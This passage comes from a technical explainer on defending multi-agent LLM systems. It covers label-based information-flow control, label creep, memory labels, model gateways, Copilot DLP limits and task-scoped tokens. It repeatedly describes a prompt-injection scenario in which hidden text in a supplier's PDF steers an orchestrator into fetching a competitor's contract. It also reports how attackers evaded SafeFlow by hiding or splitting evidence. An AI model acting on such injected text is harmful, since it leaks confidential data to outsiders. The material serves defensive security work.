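Multiplication means that the database used records together, and addition means that it brought several such combinations into one result. To save time, the database may add up the invoices first, which gives *c* × (*i*₁ + *i*₂). The answer is the same, but this expression contains three symbols, while the expanded form, *c* × *i*₁ + *c* × *i*₂, contains four. A policy that counted symbols would give different decisions depending on how the database ran the query. Data Flow Control avoids this by always using the fully expanded form.

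Recording the full origin of every result can slow a query by as little as 20% or as much as a factor of 10,000. In tests on five database systems, queries took almost no extra time when rewritten to calculate only what the policy needs. The method covers most ordinary analytical queries, but not those that use recursion or subtract one set of records from another.

It also checks one query at a time, and an agent can combine several permitted answers. Suppose the average price from all ten suppliers is 40.7 cents, and the average without Birch is 41 cents. Both averages use at least three suppliers, but together they reveal Birch's price:

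(10 × 40.7) − (9 × 41) = 38 cents

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, an earlier paper by Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2026), identifies such sequences of queries as an open problem. It also describes a policy against injection, in which the database marks text from users and agents as unsafe until it has been checked, and leaves unsafe records out of any result. This would keep a supplier's text in the ledger from reaching the records agent, provided the check was reliable.

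### Extending database rules to the harness

Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, apply the same method to an agent's tool calls. The harness stores the user's request and every tool's inputs and outputs in database tables. It treats a proposed tool call as a new row, and a policy decides whether to accept the row before the tool runs. A simplified policy for the manufacturer might be:

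```
SOURCE REQUIRED GetContractOutput C
SINK SendEmailInput E
CONSTRAINT C.supplier = E.recipient
ON FAIL RETRY('Use only the recipient''s own contract')
```

One rule allows an email only if it uses a contract that belongs to the recipient. If the call fails, the harness returns the rule it broke and the records the model may use. The model must then write a database command that takes the email's details from named tables, so the harness can check where each detail came from.

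On the AgentDyn benchmark, stopping the agent at its first violation reduced task completion by 36.2%, a general warning reduced it by 10.5%, and a specific explanation raised it by 6.5% compared with no defence. All three versions reduced the attack success rate to about zero. With the specific explanations, an agent running the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks. None of the nine other defences, including CaMeL, had both a completion rate that high and so few successful attacks.

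These results do not show that record-level rules alone would protect the manufacturer. A model wrote the policies for each benchmark task, using examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, whereas a company has to write policies before it knows what a supplier will send. The attacks were also fixed, rather than adapted to the defense. In AgentDyn, the information an agent needs and the injected instruction can be in the same document, so tracing the source does not separate them. Summers and colleagues used a language model to look for instructions in such documents, but this check has the same weakness against adaptive attacks as classifiers do.

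Free text is also difficult because it can disclose protected information without quoting it. One of their policies protects Social Security numbers by searching the agent's answer for the number itself. A similar rule would find "38 cents" in an email to Alder but would miss a statement that Alder's quotation is 8% above a competitor's. A label on the whole conversation would block both emails, but it would also block any harmless reply written after the agent had read Birch's contract.

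The manufacturer could combine the two methods. The database would work out which contracts contributed to each answer and return a label listing only the readers allowed to see all of those contracts. The gateway and harness would then carry that label through the rest of the conversation. The agent could send Alder an answer based only on Alder's own contract, but not an average that included Birch's price, unless the manufacturer had decided in advance that suppliers may see averages.

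## What happens to labels when many agents share a task?

In a system with several agents, each agent has its own conversation with its own label. When one agent sends another a message, the harness combines the message's label with the receiving conversation's label. A restriction can therefore reach agents that never opened the restricted record.

Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator keeps one conversation open all day. On Monday morning a buyer asks it whether the company is disputing any packaging invoices. The records agent finds a ledger entry with the finance department's notes on a dispute and passes it to the orchestrator. Only purchasing and finance may read that entry, so the label on the orchestrator's conversation is now {purchasing, finance}.

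An hour later, Alder asks when its contract ends. The records agent starts a new conversation for each lookup, so its answer has the usual label for Alder's contract. But the answer goes through the orchestrator, where the label becomes:

{Alder, purchasing, finance} ∩ {purchasing, finance} = {purchasing, finance}

The correspondence agent receives the end date with that label, and the harness blocks the reply to Alder. If the correspondence agent keeps its history, it can't answer Birch that afternoon either, even though Birch's question is unrelated to the dispute.

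This is label creep, and it happens because combining labels can remove readers from a list but never add one, so a conversation can only become more restricted. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that once a label rules out a recipient, nothing the agent reads afterward can lift the block. An orchestrator that handles Alder's contract and then Birch's loses both suppliers as readers, even if it never reads a secret ledger entry.

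Integrity labels are subject to the same creep. Once the orchestrator receives the intake agent's summary of Alder's PDF, everything the orchestrator writes is labeled untrusted. The payment agent would then reject even a payment that the finance department requested in the same conversation.

### How memory prolongs the restriction

Starting a new conversation for each supplier would prevent label creep if agents kept nothing between conversations, but many save notes. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. MemLineage instead attaches a label to each note, much as SPA keeps labels on stored results.

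*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies attacks in which an email leads an agent to save a harmful note that takes effect in a later session. One of its defences gives every note a permanent label when the agent writes it. A session that retrieves an untrusted note becomes untrusted and can no longer use sensitive tools. The paper includes a proof that no series of emails from the attacker can cause a sensitive tool call in such a session.

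The same rule makes label creep last longer. If the orchestrator saves a summary every evening and loads it every morning, Monday's summary carries the restriction from the disputed invoice into Tuesday's summary and every later one. Deleting Monday's summary on Wednesday wouldn't help, because Tuesday's would still have the label. Cleanup is even harder once agents have passed their memories to other agents, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026).

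*PerMIT* (2026) describes a way to endorse a single note. The system shows the exact stored text to a verifier. If the verifier accepts it, the system saves a new, trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. For example, a buyer could confirm a note saying that Alder delivers on Tuesdays. The verifier can also be a language model, in which case the endorsement depends on that model's judgment.

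### A simulation of different arrangements

The ledger entry had to pass through the orchestrator, which therefore picked up the restriction. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much such indirect routing matters.

In the simulation, a task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator assigns each call to one agent. If two agents have no direct link, a result travels between them by the shortest available path, and every agent on the path takes on the result's label. The only labels are low and high, and nothing lowers a label.

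Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. The team ran each task in up to 10,000 different orders on several arrangements:

- In a mesh, every agent has a direct link to every other agent.
- In a star, all messages go through an added orchestrator.
- In a ring, each agent has links to two neighbours.
- In a hierarchy, two managers and a supervisor pass messages between the agents.
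- Five random networks had varying numbers of links.

The measure of utility loss is the share of tool calls that either introduce the high label or run under it:

loss = high-label tool calls ÷ all tool calls

Some of this loss is unavoidable because some calls need restricted data. Gregory and colleagues therefore also calculated the loss on a baseline network, which directly links every two agents that must exchange results and has no other links. The excess loss is a network's loss minus the baseline's. For example, if 12 of 20 calls have the high label in a star network and 11 have it in the baseline network, the star's loss is 60% and its excess loss is 5 percentage points.

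With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess was about 5 points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh matched the baseline. The excess also grew with task length, because longer tasks produced more results to pass around.

Across the nine fixed arrangements, loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible direct links that exist. Spearman correlations compare rankings, so this means that denser networks almost always had less loss. With ten sensitive calls, loss had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the average length of the shortest path between two agents. With only nine arrangements, and because dense networks also tend to have short paths, it's unclear from these correlations whether density or path length matters more.

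Gregory and colleagues inferred the lost work from the labels, without running a language model or blocking any action. They assumed that a call under a high label is more likely to be denied. This method could overstate the harm, because an agent may be allowed to do a lot of internal work under a restrictive label, or understate it, because one blocked email at the end can make the whole task useless. The simulation also lets work move to an unrelated call without carrying any label, whereas a real orchestrator's instructions usually reflect what it has already read.

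### More links, more agents or fewer sensitive agents?

A mesh lets agents communicate without going through an orchestrator, but the company has to monitor more links. A star of *n* agents has *n* links to its orchestrator, while a mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 links.

| Arrangement | Links with 5 agents | Links with 20 agents | Excess loss with 5 agents and 4 sensitive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
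| Star | 5 | 20 | About 5 points |
| Mesh | 10 | 190 | None |

In a 20-call task, five points is one call. With five agents, the company would monitor twice as many links in a mesh as in a star to keep about one more call in 20 free of the high label. With 20 agents, it would monitor 170 more links. The benefit would probably be larger too, because the star's excess loss grew as the team added agents, but the number of links in a mesh grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

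The number of links is a crude measure of the work involved. If all messages go through one gateway, the same software can check 190 links as easily as 20, but someone still has to decide what each pair of agents may exchange and whether one should act on the other's requests.

Direct links can also make leaks easier. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested teams of four to six agents running real language models. They gave one agent a document containing personal details and told another to collect information as though the shared task required it. Over up to ten rounds of messages, fully connected teams were among those that leaked most, while chains and trees leaked least. Most leaks happened in the early rounds.

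No label check limited the messages in that experiment, so its results don't contradict the simulation. Direct links keep labels away from agents that don't need the data, but they give a careless or deceived agent more ways to pass the data on. A company that adds links to reduce label creep therefore depends more on the checks on those links.

In the simulation, spreading the same tasks over more agents reduced the total loss, since an agent that handles fewer calls is less likely to encounter restricted data. Total loss also fell in every arrangement when a few agents handled all the sensitive calls. But this helped the star arrangement less than it helped the baseline, because results from the sensitive agents still had to go through the orchestrator.

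The manufacturer already confines sensitive lookups to its records agent, but it sends everything through an orchestrator. With a direct link, the records agent could send Alder's end date to the correspondence agent without passing it through the orchestrator's restricted conversation. Buyers' questions about disputes would still restrict the orchestrator, but that restriction would no longer apply to every reply to a supplier.

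Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can come close to the mesh at lower cost. Their example has 70% fewer links than a mesh, but that is the expected reduction before discarding networks that leave some agents unconnected. The five-agent network they tested had a density of 0.7, or seven of ten possible links, which is only 30% fewer than a mesh. Even the baseline lost some utility, so they conclude that companies will also need ways to declassify data.

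### Reading in a separate conversation

When a document would restrict an agent's label, a temporary copy of the agent can read it instead. In Kravchenko and colleagues' design, the harness copies the agent's conversation into a "child branch", which reads the document, takes on the restriction and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as one item from a list. The original conversation keeps its old label and history.

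The manufacturer's orchestrator could use a child to check whether there was a disputed invoice. The answer "yes" would keep its own label, so the orchestrator would need separate permission to include it in an email to Alder. The answer could also be false, as any fixed-form answer could, so Kravchenko and colleagues treat trusting it as a separate decision.

Before running a tool call, their harness also calculates the label the call would produce. In one test, a single tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it to an outsider. A check based only on what the agent had already read would have allowed the call. In 1,320 protected test runs, the team observed no successful attacks, and utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%. The corresponding author's address is at Archestra, a software vendor, so independent tests would be valuable.

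*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also gives untrusted text to a subagent with its own label. Unlike the quarantined model in Willison's Dual LLM pattern, this subagent may use tools, because the label checks restrict what it can do after it reads the text.

Agents can also share less. *MNC* (2026) points out that an agent with permission to read a private record may send more of it than the next agent needs, and proposes limiting each message to what is needed. If the records agent sent only "no reply needed until the dispute ends", the finance department's notes would stay out of the orchestrator's conversation. But the shorter message would still have the same label as the notes unless the company had decided that more people could read it.

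### Keeping only the labels that mattered

The methods above keep restricted data away from agents that don't need it. Another option is to remove labels afterwards if the labeled data made no difference to an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels this precisely through a language model as an open problem.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced the answer. Suppose the orchestrator has Alder's contract and the disputed invoice in its input, and writes that the contract ends in December. The method would work as follows:

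1. The model answers using both documents, and the harness calculates the usual combined label.
2. The harness removes the invoice and measures how well the model can predict the same answer from the contract alone.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good, the model answers again with only the contract in its input.
4. The harness discards the original answer and releases the new one with the contract's label.

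The fourth step provides the guarantee. If the harness wrongly decides that the invoice had no influence, the new answer may be worse, but the model can't copy anything from a document it no longer has. This holds even if an attacker manipulated the measurement, as long as the labels on the documents are correct.

The guarantee covers the text of the answer. Whether the harness can remove the invoice still depends on the invoice's contents, so someone who notices whether a reply arrived might learn something about them. This resembles the implicit flows Denning described.

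Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model. They wrote 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a less restrictive label. The method found that label in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. On a set of news articles, the label could be improved for 647 questions. The method improved it for 57% of these with the smaller model but only 39% with the larger one. The results depended heavily on how much loss of prediction quality the harness allowed, and the best setting differed between datasets.

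Each additional label to test requires another model call. Two labels need few calls, but reader lists for many suppliers can produce an enormous number of combinations. If the recipient is known in advance, the harness can skip the search. For a reply to Alder, it can give the model only the documents that Alder may read. The search is more useful for output that different people may need later, such as an orchestrator's summary.

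An attacker can't use this method to get a false answer marked as trusted, but can make the method less useful. For example, adding distracting text may prevent the harness from finding an answer that depends only on trusted documents. The tests covered individual model calls rather than chains of agents. If the orchestrator has already combined Alder's contract and the invoice into one summary, the harness has to keep or remove the whole summary.

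An alternative that takes less compute is to ask the model which documents it used. This improved the label in 9 of the 20 agent conversations with the smaller model and in 16 with the larger one. But the harness then keeps the original answer, so if the model is wrong about which documents it used, restricted information can leave under a permissive label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) illustrates the risk with NeuroTaint, which tracks influence between agents by meaning. NeuroTaint missed some flows because a language model judged them safe after the tracker had found them.

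### SafeFlow's judgment of meaning

Dai and colleagues designed SafeFlow to catch a harmful task that agents have divided into harmless-looking steps. Its labels accumulate until the final action, so it doesn't reduce label creep. It does make label creep less disruptive, because agents can keep working under restrictive labels until they attempt something hard to undo, such as sending an email.

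A model, assisted by keyword and tool rules, first marks the request with labels from a fixed list of seven. Two labels cover protected sources, such as passwords. Four cover risky actions, such as sending data outside, and one marks text that tries to override the agents' instructions. Ordinary code then copies the labels to every message and delegated task. At each step, a model fills in a structured record of what the agent is doing and which labels apply.

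The harness holds back any risky action that cannot be undone. It applies fixed rules and releases the action only if the task requires it, the recipient is authorised and the steps leading to it don't match a forbidden pattern. The model supplies evidence for these rules but cannot approve the release.

If the white text in Alder's PDF worked, SafeFlow would connect the lookup of Birch's contract to the reply before the email left.

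On 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 94% to 97% without it. That is a much smaller loss than FIDES caused on AgentDojo, although the tasks were different. But FIDES stopped every attack in its test. When attackers hid the evidence SafeFlow looks for, or split it among more agents, they succeeded against SafeFlow 21% to 25% of the time.

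Some of these failures occur because models help assign the labels, and SafeFlow's fixed rules can only act on the labels and records they receive. With no attack aimed at the labelling model, 98.3% of the risky actions that should have carried a protected-source label still had it at the end. Adding a false claim of authorisation to the retrieved text lowered that to 93.8% and raised the attack success rate to 15.4%. In a system where code combines the labels on every input, rewording or a false claim cannot remove a label.

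Some of SafeFlow's failures were not caused by a model. If the log doesn't connect a lookup to an email, the rules treat them as unrelated events. If information about authorised recipients is missing, SafeFlow may hold back a legitimate message.

The seven labels also don't record who may read what. Alder's contract and Birch's could both count as protected sources, so SafeFlow would need accurate information about recipients to allow a reply about one and block a reply about the other. The manufacturer could keep its reader lists and use SafeFlow as an additional check on emails that the lists already permit. Then a missed label alone would not let Birch's price reach Alder.

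## What may an agent send to a model?

A reader list can stop Birch's price from reaching Alder. But if the manufacturer uses a hosted model, the model's provider has already received the price.

A model call therefore discloses data to the model's provider. The label on Birch's contract names Birch, purchasing and finance as the only permitted readers, so a strict check would forbid the harness from sending the contract to any outside model. The company has to decide which providers count as permitted readers, and it can do this once for each class of data instead of for every contract.

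### What leaves the harness

Each call to the model carries the standing instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, tool results and conversation history. Even the instructions can be sensitive, for example if they state the highest price a buyer will pay.

The harness resends the history with every call. If Birch's contract enters the input after the third of ten calls, the harness sends it seven times. If the harness switches to another provider's model for the eighth call, that provider receives the contract too, even if the only new request is to correct some spelling.

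Who may hold the data afterwards depends on who runs the model and the agent:

| Arrangement | What an outside provider receives | Who may hold it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the model | Nothing from the model call | The company, in its logs and backups, and any cloud firm that hosts its servers |
| The company's agent calls a provider's model | The whole input and the answer | The company, and the provider for as long as their contract allows |
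| The provider runs the agent | The same, plus the files and notes the harness handles, and sometimes stored credentials | The company and the provider, which may keep copies in several systems |

When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI expects the provider to secure the service and keep customers' data separate. In some systems, the provider runs the harness, but the company runs a connector inside its own network. When the harness calls the connector, the results leave the network and go to the provider.

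### Handling rules for each class of data

The manufacturer might adopt these rules. The table is an illustration, and a real company would have to adapt it to its contracts and the law.

| Data | Models and regions | Provider's retention | Redaction before sending | Company's log | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, such as purchasing terms | Any approved model, any region | Provider's usual terms | None | Full text | Allowed |
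| Internal, such as delivery records | Approved providers, EU only | 30 days | Staff names | References and decisions | Forbidden |
| Confidential, such as suppliers' contracts | One named provider, EU only, or the company's own model | None after the answer | Every field the task doesn't need | References and decisions | Forbidden |
| Restricted, such as legal advice on a dispute | The company's own model | No outside provider | Every field the task doesn't need | References and decisions | Forbidden |
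| Passwords and access keys | None | No outside provider | Always removed | The fact that the gateway removed one | Forbidden |

Published advice supports some of these entries. OpenAI recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the model's input. It also recommends logging references and decisions while minimising or redacting sensitive content, because logged prompts create privacy obligations of their own. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that an attacker may be able to manipulate prompts to extract data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so some organisations may prefer to keep sensitive data out of fine-tuning data. The classes, regions and retention periods are invented for the example.

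Retention and training need separate rules because deleting a stored prompt after 30 days doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The company can choose the model and remove fields before sending anything, but once the text arrives, it depends on the provider to honour the contract on both retention and training.

### How a model gateway applies the rules

A model gateway is a gateway on the route between the company's harnesses and its models. Suppose a buyer asks the records agent whether Alder or Birch requires longer notice to cancel an order. The database returns both contracts in full, including prices and bank details. The gateway could handle the call as follows:

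1. It identifies the task from a token that the harness attached when the buyer made the request. It doesn't rely on the model's description of the task, which injected text could change.
2. It reads the labels on everything in the input, including old messages. The most sensitive items here are the two contracts, which are confidential.
3. It finds the models allowed to receive confidential data and chooses one by cost or ability. If none is available, it refuses the call instead of using a default model.
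4. It removes the prices and bank details, and keeps the suppliers' names and notice periods.
5. It records the task, the labels, the chosen model and the removed fields, without copying the contracts into the log.
6. It labels the answer as readable only by purchasing and finance, the two groups that may read both contracts.

As a precaution, the gateway chooses the model before it removes any fields, as though it were going to send the whole contracts. If the fourth step misses a price, the price still goes only to a model that is allowed to receive it.

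The gateway protects nothing if an agent can call a provider directly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how Agentic Workflows handle this with a firewall around the agent and, for agents that support it, a proxy that carries the model traffic and may hold the provider's access key. The design doesn't include choosing a model by class of data.

GitHub also warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. The manufacturer's gateway would have a similar weakness, because a hijacked records agent could use its valid token to send the model a question the buyer never asked. The gateway would still limit which data went to which provider, but it couldn't distinguish an attacker's question from the buyer's.

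### Why removing names may not be enough

Removing a price from its own database field is easy, but removing information from free text is harder. Suppose a note from the finance department reads, "Birch missed the March delivery of waxed trays after the fire at its plant." The gateway replaces "Birch" with "Supplier 7".

If only three of the manufacturer's ten suppliers make waxed trays, the note narrows the subject to three firms. Only one of them had a fire, so even without Birch's name, the two details together could identify it to anyone in the trade, and a stranger could find it in the local news.

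If the gateway always replaces "Birch" with "Supplier 7", a reader can identify the firm by combining details from many notes. Using a new name each time makes this harder, but then the model can't link notes about the same supplier.

Software that searches for sensitive patterns doesn't solve this. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software detects protected data and stops people or programs from moving it where it shouldn't go. Microsoft's version can look for credit card numbers, passport numbers and other types of data that a company defines. But a description such as "the supplier whose plant burned down" has no recognisable form to search for. AWS treats DLP as a supplementary layer whose effectiveness depends partly on the type and volume of data.

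The gateway could also delete the mentions of the fire and the trays, but a model needs the detail about the fire to assess whether the missed delivery justifies ending the contract. Redacted text should therefore keep its original label until someone declassifies it. When a task needs only one fact, such as whether a delivery was late, the harness can send that fact instead of a redacted note.

### Labels on answers and calls to a second model

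A model can copy or paraphrase anything in its input, so its answer takes on the input's combined label. Microsoft 365 Copilot applies a simpler version of this rule. According to Microsoft, it displays the highest-priority label among the data used for an answer, and new content based on labelled files inherits the highest-priority label among those files.

Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, describes a test with material about a fictional acquisition. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation labelled Highly Confidential into a Word report, and the report had the same label. Copilot also told him the document had kept its classification, but he points out that a model wrote that sentence, so he checked the label in Word.

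Until a release on 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generated in this way didn't automatically inherit a label, according to the release notes that Kusenberg cites. Now, if Copilot can't apply a label, it notifies the user, who should resolve the problem before sharing the file. Microsoft's documentation describes a stricter rule for text meant for an existing document. Copilot doesn't add the text if the document can't take the label. This is safer because it doesn't rely on anyone acting on a notification.

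These labels form a single scale, so labeling a report Confidential when it combines Alder's and Birch's contracts doesn't exclude either supplier from reading it. To do that, the company would need a label that also encrypts the file so that only named people can open it.

Sending data to another model for checking or summarising creates another data flow, with its own recipient. In GitHub's workflows, a separate job sends a second agent the first agent's proposed output and code changes, along with the original prompt. The second agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. It uses the same AI engine as the workflow, but the workflow's author can also add outside scanners.

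Suppose the manufacturer drafts its replies on its own model to keep prices inside the company, then sends each draft to an outside classifier that looks for leaked prices. The classifier's provider would receive the prices the company wanted to protect. A harness that uses a cheaper hosted model to shorten long conversations would have the same problem.

These calls should go through the gateway like any other. The manufacturer could run the classifier itself, although a model small enough to run in-house may catch fewer leaks. Code that only compares labels avoids the problem because it doesn't need to send the text anywhere.

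### How Microsoft Purview restricts Copilot

Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for classifying and protecting a company's data. The company names and ranks its own sensitivity labels, such as Internal and Confidential. A label's name alone doesn't keep a file away from Copilot. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data loss prevention (DLP) rule applies to Copilot.

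A document's encryption sets its usage rights. According to Microsoft, these can let a person view the document but not extract text from it. Copilot won't summarise the document for that person, but can give them a link to it. Whoever encrypted the document always has the right to extract text, so Copilot can still use it to answer their questions.

A DLP rule works without encryption. The administrator selects a label, and Copilot stops using items with that label in its answers. Microsoft notes that these items can still appear in an answer's citations. If the manufacturer had a file called "Plan to drop Birch", a citation showing the title would reveal the main point.

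A separate DLP rule checks what an employee types. For instance, if the prompt contains a card number, the rule can stop Copilot from answering, or let it answer from internal data without searching the web. A web search would also send the sensitive text outside the company, to the search provider.

Microsoft's documentation lists several limits on these protections:

| Content | What the protection misses |
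|---|---|
| Emails | The label rule covers only those sent since 1 January 2025 |
| Calendar invitations | The label rule doesn't cover them |
| Files uploaded with a prompt | DLP doesn't scan their contents |
| Teams chats | Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect them |
| Data from plugins and outside connectors | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption from the original source |

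Microsoft has closed some other gaps. The label rule originally covered only files in its SharePoint and OneDrive services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on an employee's own device. Microsoft (2026) listed the extension as launched by 17 July. In October, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that a label setting now keeps files from every content-analysis feature in supported versions of those three programs.

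A label rule can't protect Birch's contract if nobody labelled it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for another assistant, Copilot Cowork. The control would exclude files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Microsoft estimated a release in January 2027.

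Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, has weaker protection than Copilot. Microsoft acknowledges that a DLP policy can't stop it from summarising labelled files. The agent checks whether the person asking may extract the text, but not whether everyone else in the channel may. Microsoft's prototype policy for Teams posts, by contrast, checks every member. If a buyer asked Channel Agent about Birch's price in a channel shared with warehouse staff, the staff could read the answer too. Another channel agent can also use the answer, which may carry the price into a second channel.

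### The 2026 Copilot fault

In early 2026, news sites reported that Copilot had summarised emails labelled confidential despite DLP policies that should have blocked this. Microsoft confirmed the fault. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, CW1226324, which attributes the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected.

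Office365ITPros reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January. The news site The Stack said it was unclear whether that was the date of the first reports or of the update that caused the fault. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers.

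Microsoft gave the same explanation to The Stack and in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, saying that the fault involved emails the user had written and gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since people can normally read their own drafts and sent mail. However, an employee's right to read an email doesn't settle whether a model may receive it. The companies had made a rule about what Copilot could process, and the protection failed to enforce it even though no attacker was involved.

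The extent of the fault remains uncertain. Microsoft didn't say in its statement how many customers were affected, and it didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations or left them.

A customer's own gateway would not have caught this, because Microsoft runs both Copilot's harness and the check that failed. Customers can still test whether Copilot withholds labeled messages. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a message labeled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The manufacturer could put a similar harmless message in each mail folder and repeat the test regularly, since an update to Copilot could break the rule again even if the manufacturer's own settings stayed the same.

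## When should one agent act on another agent's request?

The manufacturer's records agent never reads suppliers' emails. It works from the orchestrator's messages, so its harness needs a rule for a message requesting Birch's contract. The rule has to cover who sent the message, what that sender may request, and whether an outsider's text influenced the request.

| Request for Birch's contract | Did the named sender send it? | May that sender ask for it? | Did outside text shape it? |
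|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown program poses as the orchestrator | No | No | Unknown |
| The correspondence agent asks, though its job is only to send mail | Yes | No | Unknown |
| The orchestrator asks because a buyer wants to compare suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The orchestrator asks because of the white text in Alder's PDF | Yes | Yes, if it may read every contract | Yes |

The orchestrator's two requests could have exactly the same wording.

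### What a signature proves

To sign a message, software combines the message's text with a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

Without such a check, an attacker inside the company's network could send the records agent messages that appear to come from the orchestrator. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its 2026 list for agentic applications. In its announcement of the list, OWASP (2025) mentions forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents.

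Suppose the manufacturer's agents sign everything they send:

1. The intake agent's model reads Alder's PDF and lists three requests in its summary, including the one for competitors' prices.
2. The intake agent's harness signs the summary.
3. The orchestrator's harness checks the signature, which is valid because the intake agent did write the summary.
4. The orchestrator's model asks for Birch's contract, and its harness signs that request too.
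5. The records agent's harness finds a valid signature and runs the query.

Every signature is genuine, and the signatures even protect the injected request from alteration on the way.

Signatures on A2A's Agent Cards have the same limit. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that before signing, software puts the card's data into a standard order and format so that the same card always produces the same text. Checking the signature exposes a copied card in which an attacker has changed only the address. A valid signature doesn't make the card's description safe to put in a model's input, because a hostile operator can sign a description that contains an injection. Ghumare therefore treats choosing which organisations to trust as separate from checking the signature.

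### Authority for one task

The orchestrator may request any contract because buyers sometimes need to compare contracts. That standing permission is much wider than a reply to Alder requires. OpenAI recommends giving an agent authority for each task instead. When a person or system starts a task, the company's identity service creates a task token, a record tied to whoever or whatever started the task and to the running agent. The token can also state the task's purpose and limits. The agent's harness exchanges it for narrower credentials, each valid for a short time and for a specific resource and action.

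For Alder's email, the process could be:

1. Ordinary code matches the sender's address to the supplier list and requests a task token under the purchasing department's standing instruction. The token names purchasing as the authority, the orchestrator as the agent and "answer Alder" as the purpose. For ten minutes, it permits the orchestrator to read Alder's contract and invoices, record Alder's quotation and send one email to Alder.
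2. The orchestrator assigns the lookups to the records agent. The identity service issues that agent a token for reading Alder's contract and invoices, with no permission to send anything.
3. The records agent's harness exchanges this token for a one-minute credential that the contracts database accepts only for Alder's contract.
4. If the white text has led the orchestrator to ask for Birch's contract as well, the database refuses, because the credential doesn't cover it.
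5. The correspondence agent receives a separate credential for one email to Alder.

If A₁ is the set of actions the first token permits, and A₂ and A₃ are the sets after two further exchanges, the identity service enforces:

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

An agent can then pass on some of its authority but never add to it, whatever its model writes. The capability in Hardy's compiler example worked similarly, because the request carried the authority to access the file.

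If a buyer notices something wrong, the company has to both end the task and revoke the credential to cancel the agent's authority. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a credential valid at another service, and that revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way.

The order of the steps matters too. In the example, code sets the limits before any model reads the PDF. If the orchestrator's model set them after reading the intake agent's summary, the white text could lead it to add Birch's contract to the list, and the identity service would issue a valid token for that contract.

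Some tasks also need wide authority. A buyer may ask the orchestrator to compare Alder's new quotation with Birch's contract. The token must then cover Birch's contract while Alder's PDF is in the model's input, so only the reader list stops Birch's price from reaching Alder. A token that permits one email to Alder also permits that email to accept the quotation.

The token therefore limits what an injected request can obtain, but it doesn't show whether outside text shaped the request. An integrity label can record that. If the orchestrator's message is labeled "untrusted, from Alder", the records agent's harness can restrict the request to records that Alder may read. A buyer's request from a conversation with no outside text could still reach every contract.

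### The IETF draft on agent identity

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a system from existing standards, mainly OAuth 2.0, which already lets one program act for a user without the user's password. The six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta.

Each agent has one identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. An access token has separate fields for the agent and for the person or system it represents, and the server must use both to decide what access to allow. The contracts database could therefore give a buyer's agent less access than the buyer. Static API keys are fixed strings that often stay valid for months, and the draft calls them unsuitable for identifying agents. It also forbids giving the model any credentials, so that an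 injected instruction can't make the model reveal them.

The draft recommends using transaction tokens inside a service. If a payment service passes an ordinary access token between its internal parts, someone who finds the token in a log could use it to start another payment. A transaction token is tied to one transaction and its details, so a thief couldn't use a token for a €4,200 payment to request €42,000.

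The draft doesn't specify how to turn a task written in ordinary language into a list of permissions. It leaves this to a planning step that runs before the agent requests access. In the boxes example, the white text could widen the orchestrator's authority during that step.

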